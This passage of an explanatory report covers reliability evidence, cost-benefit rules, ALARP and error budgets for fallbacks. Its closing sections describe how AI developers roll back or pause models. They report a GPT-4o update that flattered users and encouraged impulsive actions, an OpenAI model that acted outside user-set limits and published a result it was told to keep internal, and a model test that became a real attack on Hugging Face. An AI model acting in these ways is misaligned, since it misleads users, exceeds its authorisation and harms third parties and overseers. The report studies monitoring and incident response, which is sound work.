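With the other inputs in the cost formula fixed, the expected benefit of the fallback depends only on the mean failure rate. At one-quarter weight, the company expects to lose $243,000 a year on the fallback if it has had no failures and $6,000 if it has had one, so a single failure raises the expected benefit by $237,000 a year. At one-fifth weight, the fallback is worthwhile after one failure, with an expected gain of $24,000 a year. At full weight, it is still far from worthwhile after one failure.

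There is no strong reason to prefer a weight of one-quarter to one-fifth. The company should choose the weight before an incident, because afterwards a manager can pick whichever weight supports the decision they already prefer. It can also consider how much the other systems differ from one another when setting the weight. A higher weight on their average is reasonable if their failure rates are similar, but the weight should be low if all four failures came from one badly run company, because the average is then a poor guide to anyone else's risk.

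Insurers have long had to generalise from short histories when they take on new customers, and they call their solution credibility weighting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies it to driverless cars that move into new operating conditions.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The gamma distribution is mathematically convenient, but the company has no reason to think its beliefs have that shape. The shape hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it can change the answer when there have been no failures. Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and colleagues have developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference that avoids choosing a shape. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its engineering target. The method then uses the least favourable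 of all the distributions consistent with that belief.

In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε. The aim is to show that the rate is below some less demanding limit p. If no failures have occurred, the least favourable distribution puts the whole of θ exactly at the target and the rest only just above p. A system that barely misses the limit is the kind of bad system that a clean record has most trouble ruling out. After a quiet exposure T, the odds that the system meets the limit are approximately

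[θ ÷ (1 − θ)] × e^((p − ε)T)

For 95% confidence, these odds have to reach 19 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND question, using a target of 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars meet the target, the odds start at 9 to 1 and only have to rise by a factor of 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

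The payment company can do the same. Suppose its engineers are 90% confident before launch that the fraud model will fail no more than once in a century. They could then show that the rate is below 0.156 failures a year after about five years without a failure, instead of 19. If they start with 50% confidence, they need about 20 years. Three years without a failure would raise their confidence that the rate is below the limit only from 90% to 93%, so nearly all of that confidence would predate the system's operation.

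The theorem guarantees a minimum level of confidence if the starting belief is sound and failures are independent and happen at a constant rate. The starting belief needs separate justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on history, such as the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved free of safety faults, or on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A fraud model has no such subsystem unless someone builds one, so a starting belief of 90% would be hard to justify there.

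Once failures occur, the method also requires many more miles than the classical calculation, about 79 billion rather than five billion in the case with 43 deaths. However long the system runs without failing, the method cannot support a claim that the system is better than its target.

Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case assumption for confidence in a limit on the failure rate is not the worst case for the average failure rate, and that reusing it for the average gives an answer that is too optimistic. The cost formula needs the average, so an operator has to calculate it separately.

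Missing detail in an operating log can also mislead an assessor. A car's safety monitor can miss a danger or intervene when there is none, and a log may count both simply as failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A log should therefore separate the failures a fallback missed from the times it activated unnecessarily.

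### When the system or its surroundings change

All these calculations assume the system does not change, but an adaptive system rarely stays the same for long. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same version of the software, and every version needs some road testing.

If the payment company retrains its fraud model every month, no version runs for more than a month. Taken alone, a month without a failure is consistent with a rate of up to 36 failures a year. The company could instead treat each retraining as a repeat of the same process and count 36 retrainings without a failure. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3/36, or 8.3%, for each retraining. At 12 retrainings a year, that is one failure a year, the same limit that three years without a failure gives. Counting retrainings instead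 of years adds no evidence, and it assumes that the next retraining will resemble the earlier ones.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence an old version of a self-driving car provides about the safety of a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The distance the new version has to drive then depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

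| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the assessor is one percentage point short of certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version has to drive another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it has to drive more than twice as far as the old one did, because the comparison with the old version is the assessor's only reason to trust it. Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles on the old version make it harder to justify trust in the new one, because they suggest that the old version was exceptionally good, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

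Waymo's crash statistics combine all its software releases, because separate figures would each rest on too few miles. The company evaluates each new release separately before using it. Its mileage is also growing so fast that almost a fifth of the total through June came from the last three months, given the more than 220 million miles that Waymo (2026) reported through March. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is an average over past versions and is weaker evidence about the next one.

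Engineers sometimes predict reliability by extending the trend in past failures. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted reliability growth models to human takeovers during 51 months of Waymo's road tests. They considered such models valuable for planning tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues later argued against basing safety decisions on them. An update can make a system worse even during a long period of improvement, and a human takeover is a different event from a crash.

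Operating conditions can change even when the software does not. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has driven safely through winter and continues into summer in the same city. In its numerical example, dangerous conditions make up 14% of winter situations and 9% of summer ones, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. Yet 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

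That example goes from harder conditions to easier ones. An operator moving from easier conditions to harder ones has much less evidence to use. The cities in Waymo's data have no appreciable snowfall, so the results provide no direct evidence about driving in snow. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites. According to *Data*, federal records contained no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so Waymo presumably based the pause on something other than reported crashes there.

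### Clusters, growth and very large losses

Failures often come in groups, because one bad update or attacker can cause several. Suppose each underlying cause produces five failures on average. Three years without a failure then limit the rate of causes to one a year, and so the rate of failures to five a year instead of one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this by treating as unknown both the chance that a run fails and the chance that a run fails when the previous one did.

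Running more copies of a system adds little evidence about faults that would affect all of them at once. If 1,000 servers run the same fraud model for a year, they provide 1,000 server-years of evidence about broken disks, but only one year of evidence about a fault in the model that would affect every server on the same day.

Wider use makes rare failures more frequent even if each mile or payment is as safe as before. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, a type of crash that happens once in 100 million miles will happen about twice a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares reported incidents involving driverless vehicles with the miles driven in California. The monthly number of incidents rose slightly while the rate per million miles fell, which the paper interprets as a sign that growing deployment drives the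 count. But neither trend was statistically significant, and the incidents came from several jurisdictions while the miles came only from California.

Growth can also produce failures that did not occur at a smaller scale, such as the backlog of confirmation requests from Waymo vehicles during the San Francisco power outage. Crash rates per mile would have given little warning of this, because the vehicles were standing still.

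Even an operator that knows its failure rate may not know its average loss. Suppose every relevant failure costs at least $100,000 and, for any amount from there up, 43.5% of the failures that cost at least that much also cost at least twice as much. In this heavy-tailed distribution, half of all failures cost less than about $178,000, but the average is $600,000 because the costliest 1% account for 46% of all losses.

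An operator with seven failures on record has a 93% chance of having seen none of the costliest 1% of failures. Its average recorded loss will then be about $325,000, little more than half the true average, and the cost formula will undervalue the fallback. If the tail is only slightly heavier, the mathematical average becomes infinite, and the average of recorded losses will not converge as more data comes in. Real losses still have a ceiling, since an operator and its customers can lose only what they have. An operator that suspects a heavy tail should estimate that ceiling directly and not rely on the average of its past losses.

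### What simulation, fault injection and staged release add

Simulation can produce many dangerous situations in a short time, so it is good at finding faults. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving abilities they checked for, and its estimated crash rate was about three per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. A short test is enough to reject a system that crashes about once every 330 miles, but showing that a system is safe enough to accept takes far longer.

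To estimate a failure rate from simulation, engineers simulate rare situations far more often than they occur, then adjust the result for how rare they really are. Suppose a car meets a child running into the road once in 100,000 miles, and hits the child in one simulated case out of 1,000. That comes to one such crash in 100 million miles. Engineers can estimate the share of encounters that end in a crash within a day of simulation, if the simulated children and brakes behave like real ones. How often the encounters happen has to be measured on real roads, and the calculation leaves out any situation that nobody thought of.

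Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about crashes caused by human mistakes, but they cannot cover crashes that only a driverless car would have.

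Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, such as cutting off a fraud model's data, to see whether the fallback takes over. It can measure coverage and the probability of failure on demand much faster than waiting for real failures, but it can't measure how often the data will fail. The rule of three applies to trials as well as years. If the fallback works in all 30 of 30 independent trials, the rule puts the upper limit on its probability of failure on demand at about 10%, and 300 successes would lower that limit to 1%.

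In the payment company's example, the fallback beats doing nothing as long as it fails in less than 23% of emergencies. Twelve successful trials in a row are enough to show that:

0.77¹² ≈ 0.04

The company could run those trials in a few weeks, whereas it would need 19 years without a failure to show that the failure rate is below break-even. But repeating one fault twelve times provides evidence only about that fault, and the trials are informative only if the injected faults resemble real ones.

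A staged release provides real evidence, but slowly. If the payment company handles 350 million payments a year and gives a new model 1% of them for a week, the model processes about 67,000. If it makes no serious mistakes, the upper limit on its rate of serious mistakes is about one in 22,000 payments. At full volume, that limit would still allow almost 16,000 serious mistakes a year. The main benefit of the first stage is that a bad model harms 1% of customers instead of all of them.

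An operator also has to decide how quickly to expand. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an operator that doubles its total exposure has only an even chance of avoiding failure along the way. For a 95% chance, the next stage can add only about 5% to the exposure so far. Few companies would accept such slow growth, so they either take a larger risk or rely on other reasons to trust the system. Bishop and colleagues combine the two in what they call confidence bootstrapping. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the operator uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a minimum chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period. The operator keeps the deployment small at first and expands it as safe operation raises that minimum.

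A staged release can still miss a fault that appears only under full load, on a particular date or with an unusual input, as Google's did before its outage in June 2025.

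## Decision rules for when the numbers are poor

An operator with a short operating record may not know whether its system will fail once every three years or once every thirty. Across that range, the net-benefit formula can give anything from a large gain to a large loss. Many organisations therefore use a simpler rule to replace the calculation or check it.

### Why managers reject worthwhile fallbacks

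Even a good estimate may not persuade a manager to pay for prevention. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why, using case studies of improvement programmes in companies. Staff divide their time between production and improving the production process. If they stop improving it, output rises at once because they have more hours for production. The process deteriorates later, so managers see the gain before the harm. When performance falls, managers often demand more effort, which leaves even less time for improvement.

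A team that skips six months of fallback tests can release more features during those months, and nobody complains about an idle fallback that has stopped working. This gives companies an incentive to underspend on fallbacks, though the case studies don't measure by how much they do. A rule that managers accepted in advance makes it harder for them to cancel the tests in a busy month.

The operator's accounts also leave out losses to other people. Suppose a driverless-car company could spend $480,000 a year on a fallback that would save it $300,000 in towing and lost fares. The fallback would also save the city $400,000 by preventing delays to ambulances and other traffic. The combined savings would exceed the cost by $220,000 a year, but the company would lose $180,000 a year by building the fallback. A rule imposed from outside can change the company's decision even though better estimates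 won't.

### Tolerable-risk targets

Companies that run chemical plants and refineries often start by deciding how frequently they could tolerate a particular accident. They then calculate how much protection they need:

required reduction = unprotected rate ÷ tolerable rate

If the payment company expects 0.2 serious failures a year and will tolerate 0.01, it needs to reduce the rate by a factor of 20.

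Engineers can combine several protections to reach the target. *Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA* (2023) gives an example in which a dangerous event starts 2.5 times a year. The first protection stops 90% of these events, and the second stops 99% of the rest. Together they cut the accident rate by a factor of 1,000, to 0.0025 a year. Engineers can multiply the two reduction factors only if the protections are independent of each other and of the dangerous event. If 1% of the events disable both protections, the overall factor is only about 91.

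For a fallback with coverage c and probability of failure on demand q, the factor is

1 ÷ [1 − c(1 − q)]

The payment company's fallback has a coverage of 0.8 and a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, so it prevents 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of failures and reduces the failure rate by a factor of only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 3.6.

| Design | Coverage | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction factor |
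|---|---|---|---|
| Present fallback | 80% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Degraded mode that never fails | 80% | 0% | 5 |
| Better detection | 95% | 10% | 6.9 |
| Better detection and a better degraded mode | 97% | 2% | 20 |

Better detection is worth more here than a more reliable degraded mode. As long as the trigger misses a fifth of failures, no degraded mode can achieve a factor above 5. To reach 20, the company needs a trigger that catches at least 95% of failures, a second protection for the failures the trigger misses, or a primary system that fails less often.

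The rule doesn't require an exact estimate of the loss, but it does require a failure rate. After three years without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about one failure a year. A cautious engineer using that limit would ask for a factor of 100 instead of 20. The rule also doesn't account for cost, so it can require a very expensive improvement to a system that just misses the target but none to one that just meets it.

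Targets can also become stricter than anyone intended. In Britain, the nuclear regulator's guidance sets a radiation target for the public of 0.02 millisieverts, while the average person receives 2.6 a year from all sources. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) calls this target overly conservative and blames it for costly upgrades with no health benefit. A sensible target depends on how much harm each upgrade prevents and what it costs, so the comparison with average exposure isn't enough to judge this one. The government asked an expert panel to clarify the terms by June 2026, but Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

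### As low as reasonably practicable

British law has a more open-ended rule for health and safety risks. Employers must reduce these risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety engineers usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, traces the test to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Under this test, an employer would not have to spend £1m to save five workers from bruised knees, but would clearly have to spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

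HSE usually doesn't require a calculation. It first asks whether the employer follows recognised good practice for the hazard. An employer who wants to do something different has to show that it works at least as well. Relying on good practice helps an operator who can't estimate a failure rate, but a new technology may have no established good practice. The operator then has to follow whatever practice is relevant and consider further measures from first principles.

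When the answer still isn't clear, the operator can compare costs and benefits, but the comparison is weighted towards safety. HSE has no formula for deciding when costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits. As a starting point, its nuclear inspectors have accepted that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they have used a factor of two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

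Suppose a factory considers a fallback for a learned controller. It would cost £150,000 a year, prevent £30,000 of damage to the plant and reduce harm to workers by an amount valued at £50,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects it, because the benefits total only £80,000. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers major hazards, the factory first subtracts its own savings from the cost:

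(£150,000 − £30,000) ÷ £50,000 = 2.4

With a limit of three, the factory has to build the fallback. If failures are half as frequent as it thought, the ratio rises to 5.4 and it no longer has to. HSE therefore expects operators to vary uncertain inputs such as the failure rate, especially when they want to show that a measure isn't worth its cost. The operator has to justify leaving the measure out, which is harder to do with poor data.

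Engineers on a London railway project used this test for a very rare event, a derailment in the Connaught Tunnel. SCSC's *ALARP* (2018), a presentation for safety engineers, describes their analysis of structures that would contain a derailed train. Without containment, they expected harm equivalent to one death in about 150 years. Containment would reduce that to one in about 1,250 years, preventing about 0.29 deaths over 50 years. At £2m for each death prevented, the value Timms used for process plants, the benefit would be about £580,000 before discounting. The project multiplied the benefit by three, so containment would be required if it cost no more than about £1.74m. The engineers studied the question from November 2012 to May 2016, so applying the rule can take a lot of work.

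Critics say the test demands too much. In November 2025, a taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) notes that in 2011 a judge in Britain's highest court called the existing test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. Nail's law firm had proposed much the same replacement to the taskforce, so he isn't a neutral observer. The government responded in March 2026 that it would define gross disproportion in law for the nuclear industry and intended to do so by the end of the year.

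The Adam Smith Institute's *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* argues for abolishing the duty. In the think tank's view, regulators keep asking for more safety measures because they are blamed for accidents but don't bear the cost of delay. This is the reverse of Repenning and Sterman's problem, in which managers bear the cost of prevention and get no credit for it. The institute notes that France and Finland built reactors like Hinkley Point C for 27% and 53% less. Those figures do not isolate the effect of the duty, because Britain had also lost many skilled workers since it last finished a reactor in 1995.

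In a similar dispute over radiation, the US nuclear regulator has proposed dropping the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" while keeping the maximum limits. In the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation safety practice* (2026), a nuclear consultant who supports the change calls the requirement a "moving target". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that parts of the proposal could raise permitted doses in some cases. A fixed limit is easier to plan for, but an operator that already meets it has no duty to make even cheap improvements.

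### Error budgets

Google uses error budgets to divide engineers' time between new features and reliability. A team sets an objective, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully, and the remaining 0.1% is its error budget. In Thurgood (2018), *Example Error Budget Policy*, a game receives a million requests in four weeks, so its budget is 1,000 errors. If the game has more than 1,000 errors, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the game meets its objective again.

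O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* defends the rule by arguing that 100% reliability is the wrong target for almost everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. Google Cloud adds that reliability above the objective is useful only as a buffer, and encourages teams to use the surplus for more frequent releases or for tests that uncover hidden problems. Teams don't need to predict failures, because they only count errors that have already happened. The rule works well for frequent failures caused by the team's own changes.

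An error budget is a poor guide to rare, large losses because it counts every error equally. The payment company handles about 27 million payments in four weeks, so an objective of 99.9% would allow 27,000 errors. If the budget counted only missing or late replies, the three-week fraud in the company's invented log, which cost $5m, would have used none of it, because the model answered every payment promptly. The company could count wrong decisions too, but it would learn about many of them only weeks later.

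Google's engineers now acknowledge this limit. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, by Falzone and Treynor Sloss, says that some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, must never occur, which means an error budget of zero. But a budget of zero gives no warning, because it remains intact until the loss that the team wanted to prevent has occurred.

One example is an adaptive system at Google that adjusts how much computing capacity each internal service may use. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the system reduces the quota. In 2021, faulty measurements made an important service appear to use far less than it did, and the system calculated a quota that was much too small. It waited several weeks before applying the change so that someone could intervene, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone, and the reduction caused a significant outage. Counting failed requests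 during those weeks would not have revealed the danger.

Google now also uses a hazard analysis called STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed. Engineers ask what would happen if each action a system can take were missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. They also examine the measurements each action depends on. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis takes engineer-weeks and that the analyses have found hundreds of possible failures. They don't report how many of these would have caused an outage, so the savings are unknown. But if an analysis took eight engineer-weeks at $5,000 each, it would cost $40,000. That is a tenth of what the payment company would spend on its fallback every year, which makes the analysis a reasonable first investment for a rare and expensive failure.

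### Spending in stages

An operator that can't yet justify a full fallback can buy cheap, general measures first and decide in advance what would make it spend more. The first stage should include a way to stop the system, a tested rollback, readable logs and a few drills. These measures help with many kinds of failure and provide better data for the next decision, because drills show how long a repair takes and logs show which failures a trigger could have detected.

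The operator then names the events that will release more money.

| Event | What it changes | What the operator pays for next |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | The failure rate may be higher than assumed | An investigation and a fallback design |
| Tenfold rise in use | Failures may be more frequent and more costly | A test at full load and a new cost calculation |
| Move to irreversible actions | Rollback can no longer undo the harm | Limits, human approval or a fallback before the move |

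A near miss usually justifies an investigation before it justifies a whole fallback. After three years without a failure, and with other companies' experience at one-quarter weight, the payment company's estimated rate was 0.077 failures a year. If its engineers judge that a near miss had a 30% chance of becoming a serious failure, they can count it as 0.3 failures:

(1 + 0.3) ÷ 13 = 0.1

That is still below the break-even rate of 0.156. If the investigation reveals a fault that other parts of the system share, the company has reason to raise the estimate further.

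Waiting for a tenfold rise in use may be too late. If the system now fails 0.05 times a year and failures rise in proportion to payments, the fallback breaks even when use has roughly tripled. A company that expects use to triple in a year and needs nine months to build a fallback should start within about three months.

The third event requires the strictest timing. When a fraud system moves from recommending account freezes to sending money or permanently closing accounts, the operator has to finish the new protection before allowing the first such action, because the first failure may cause an irreversible loss.

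Thurgood's policy is a useful precedent for handling these release events. If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week error budget, the team must investigate it and give at least one repair the highest priority. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the repair goes into the next quarter's plan. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation. An operator can copy the fixed threshold, the compulsory response and the naming of someone to settle disputes. Without them, managers can treat a near miss as proof that the system works, as people did in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

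### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when nobody can agree on the probability of each outcome. Regret is the difference between the cost of an option and the cost of the best option for what actually happened. The rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the payment company believes its failure rate could be either 0.05 or 0.4 a year but has no idea which is more likely. The costs below, in millions of dollars a year, come from the earlier example.

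| Choice | Cost at 0.05 failures | Cost at 0.4 failures | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.250 | 2.000 | 0.764 |
| Drills only | 0.300 | 1.700 | 0.464 |
| Fallback only | 0.576 | 1.248 | 0.326 |
| Both | 0.662 | 1.236 | 0.412 |

The rule selects the fallback. If failures turn out to be rare, the company will have overspent by $326,000 a year, but every other choice could lead to a larger regret.

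Economists such as Charles Manski have defended minimax regret for policy decisions in which the data don't support a single set of probabilities. The rule avoids the false precision of an invented probability, but its result depends heavily on which scenarios are included. If the company lowers its upper rate from 0.4 to 0.3, the largest regret from drills falls to $244,000, while the fallback's stays at $326,000, so the rule selects drills. A manager who wants a particular answer can get it by adding or removing an extreme scenario. The rule also gives a very unlikely scenario the same weight as a likely one. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that adding an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others.

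It is therefore most useful for showing which disagreement matters. In this example, managers need to discuss whether 0.4 failures a year is believable, but they don't have to settle the exact failure rate.

### When waiting is worthwhile

Building a fallback costs money that the operator can't fully recover, so it may be better to wait for more information. Waiting is useful only if that information could change the decision.

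After one failure in three years, the payment company estimated a rate of 0.154 failures a year and expected to lose about $6,000 a year on a fallback. If it waits one more year, it has an 86% chance of seeing no failure, which would lower the estimate to 0.143 and make the fallback a clear loss on average. If it sees another failure, the estimate would rise to at least 0.214 and the fallback would gain at least $180,000 a year on average. Waiting, and building only if there is another failure, gives an expected gain of about $28,000 a year after that year, compared with a small expected loss from building now.

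If the company has had no failures in three years, waiting another year would help very little with this decision. Even one failure in that year would raise its estimated rate only to 0.143, which is still below break-even.

These calculations compare the fallback only with doing nothing, and they use average losses. Another failure might cost $5m, so waiting for one is a poor way to learn if the company can't afford that loss. The company can often buy information for less. Suppose the failure rate is 0.2, and the fallback's coverage is equally likely to be 60% or 90%. The drills would save $100,000 a year either way. The fallback would lose $18,000 a year at the lower coverage and save $213,000 at the higher one, an average saving of $97,500. Without more information, the company should choose the drills.

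If fault-injection tests could reveal the coverage first, the company would build the fallback when coverage was 90% and choose the drills when it was 60%:

0.5 × $213,000 + 0.5 × $100,000 = $156,500

The information is worth $56,500 a year, so the company should be willing to pay for several weeks of realistic tests. An imperfect test would be worth less. If the tests would take a year and the company plans to introduce irreversible actions next month, it should delay those actions instead of relying on an untested estimate.

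### The legal minimum

The law requires some systems to have a stop or override, even if the operator considers it poor value. In Britain, HSE says the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable already applies to AI that affects health and safety at work.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, those people must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires resilience to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article does not require a fallback. If a system continues to learn after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. Neither article sets a maximum time for stopping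 the system.

Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Like the act's incident-reporting rules, these duties do not cover fraud detection, and road vehicles come under separate approval rules.

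The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires a payment company in the EU to test its continuity plans at least once a year, including switches to redundant equipment. These tests can show that failover works, but failover does not help when the fraud model itself is faulty.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) advises organisations to have mechanisms for overriding, disengaging or deactivating AI systems that perform inconsistently with their intended use, and to assign responsibility for these mechanisms. Assigning responsibility costs little and means that staff don't have to work out during an incident who is allowed to stop the system.

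## What AI developers roll back, restrict or stop when a model fails

When a large AI model fails, its developer can withdraw it, restrict its use or stop training its successor. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal for preparing these responses in advance, divides the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. A later paper from the same institute, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), lists the corrections a developer can make: restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid some uses or shut the model down. O'Brien and colleagues also discuss what might deter a developer, including harm to its own business and coordination problems.

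### Five responses and their limits

| Response | Speed | Cost to users | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier model | About a day for ChatGPT in 2025 | They lose the new model's improvements | Advice that people have already followed |
| Sending some requests to another model | Almost immediate, if engineers have built the route | Weaker answers, sometimes to harmless questions | Answers from before the trigger fired |
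| Restricting features or users | Minutes, if the control already exists | Some people lose a service they rely on | Harm that users have already done |
| Suspending a release | Immediate | They wait longer for the model | The publication of an earlier model |
| Pausing training | Under a minute with OpenAI's newest stop system | None at first, but later models arrive late | Actions that agents have already taken |

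Diverting only some requests is the most selective of these measures. A classifier (a small model that sorts requests) might send questions about computer security to an older model that knows less about attacks, while the new model answers everything else. Like any trigger, the classifier will sometimes be wrong, diverting some questions that aren't about security and missing some that are. The older model may also have the same fault as the new one.

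Developers can also restrict a product for new customers only. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because it was short of computing capacity. Existing subscribers kept the plan. A developer could do the same to limit the spread of a faulty feature while engineers investigate.

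None of these responses works on a model whose weights are public. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can run a copy that the developer can't change or switch off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason in July 2025 when he indefinitely delayed an open model for more safety tests, Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch* reported. The developer of such a model therefore has to do all its testing before release.

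### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched user feedback and internal measurements over the next two days, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. They started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

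Detection therefore took longer than the repair. Recognising the problem on Friday evening could have saved about two days, while a rollback twice as fast would have saved 12 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small share of them could have received a great deal of bad advice in two days.

OpenAI was partly prepared, because it had kept the previous version and could return to it. The prompt change was an improvised stopgap while the slower rollback ran. But OpenAI lacked a trigger for the response, because none of its tests before release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but managers released the model because the measurements looked good and users in a small trial liked it.

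That trial judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on those same ratings. A model that learns to please users will do well on such a test, so a larger trial would have had the same weakness. This resembles a common-cause failure, since one misleading signal affected both the model and the check on it.

OpenAI afterwards added tests for flattery and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

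### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. The company let a limited group of staff use the model under monitoring. It paused access after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, including some outside the limits its users had set.

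OpenAI had prepared for a pause by keeping the group of users small, but it designed most of the later safeguards in response to failures. Engineers turned these failures into tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. They also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, since each action can look acceptable on its own. When the monitor detects a possible problem, it can pause the session and prompt the user to check it.

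Engineers tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Replaying is a limited test because it covers known failures, which the model doesn't always repeat. The company restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. The first version of the monitor interrupted users too often, so engineers have been adjusting it to reduce false alarms.

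Pausing a model can't reverse everything it has already done. In one case, the model had instructions to report a research result only inside the company, but it also published the result on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cite it. The result was a harmless improvement in training a small language model. If the model had published customers' data, closing the submission just as quickly would have helped far less.

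### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a test of OpenAI's models turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each research task before letting it resume.

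OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It did this because of the incident and because of early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross its "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*.

Much of this response was improvised, even though some of the necessary protection already existed. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, safeguards already used in its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe, but the company hadn't applied its monitoring to all research tasks in which models used tools. Extending an existing safeguard is usually cheaper than building a new one, so an operator can learn a lot by listing where its fallback doesn't run.

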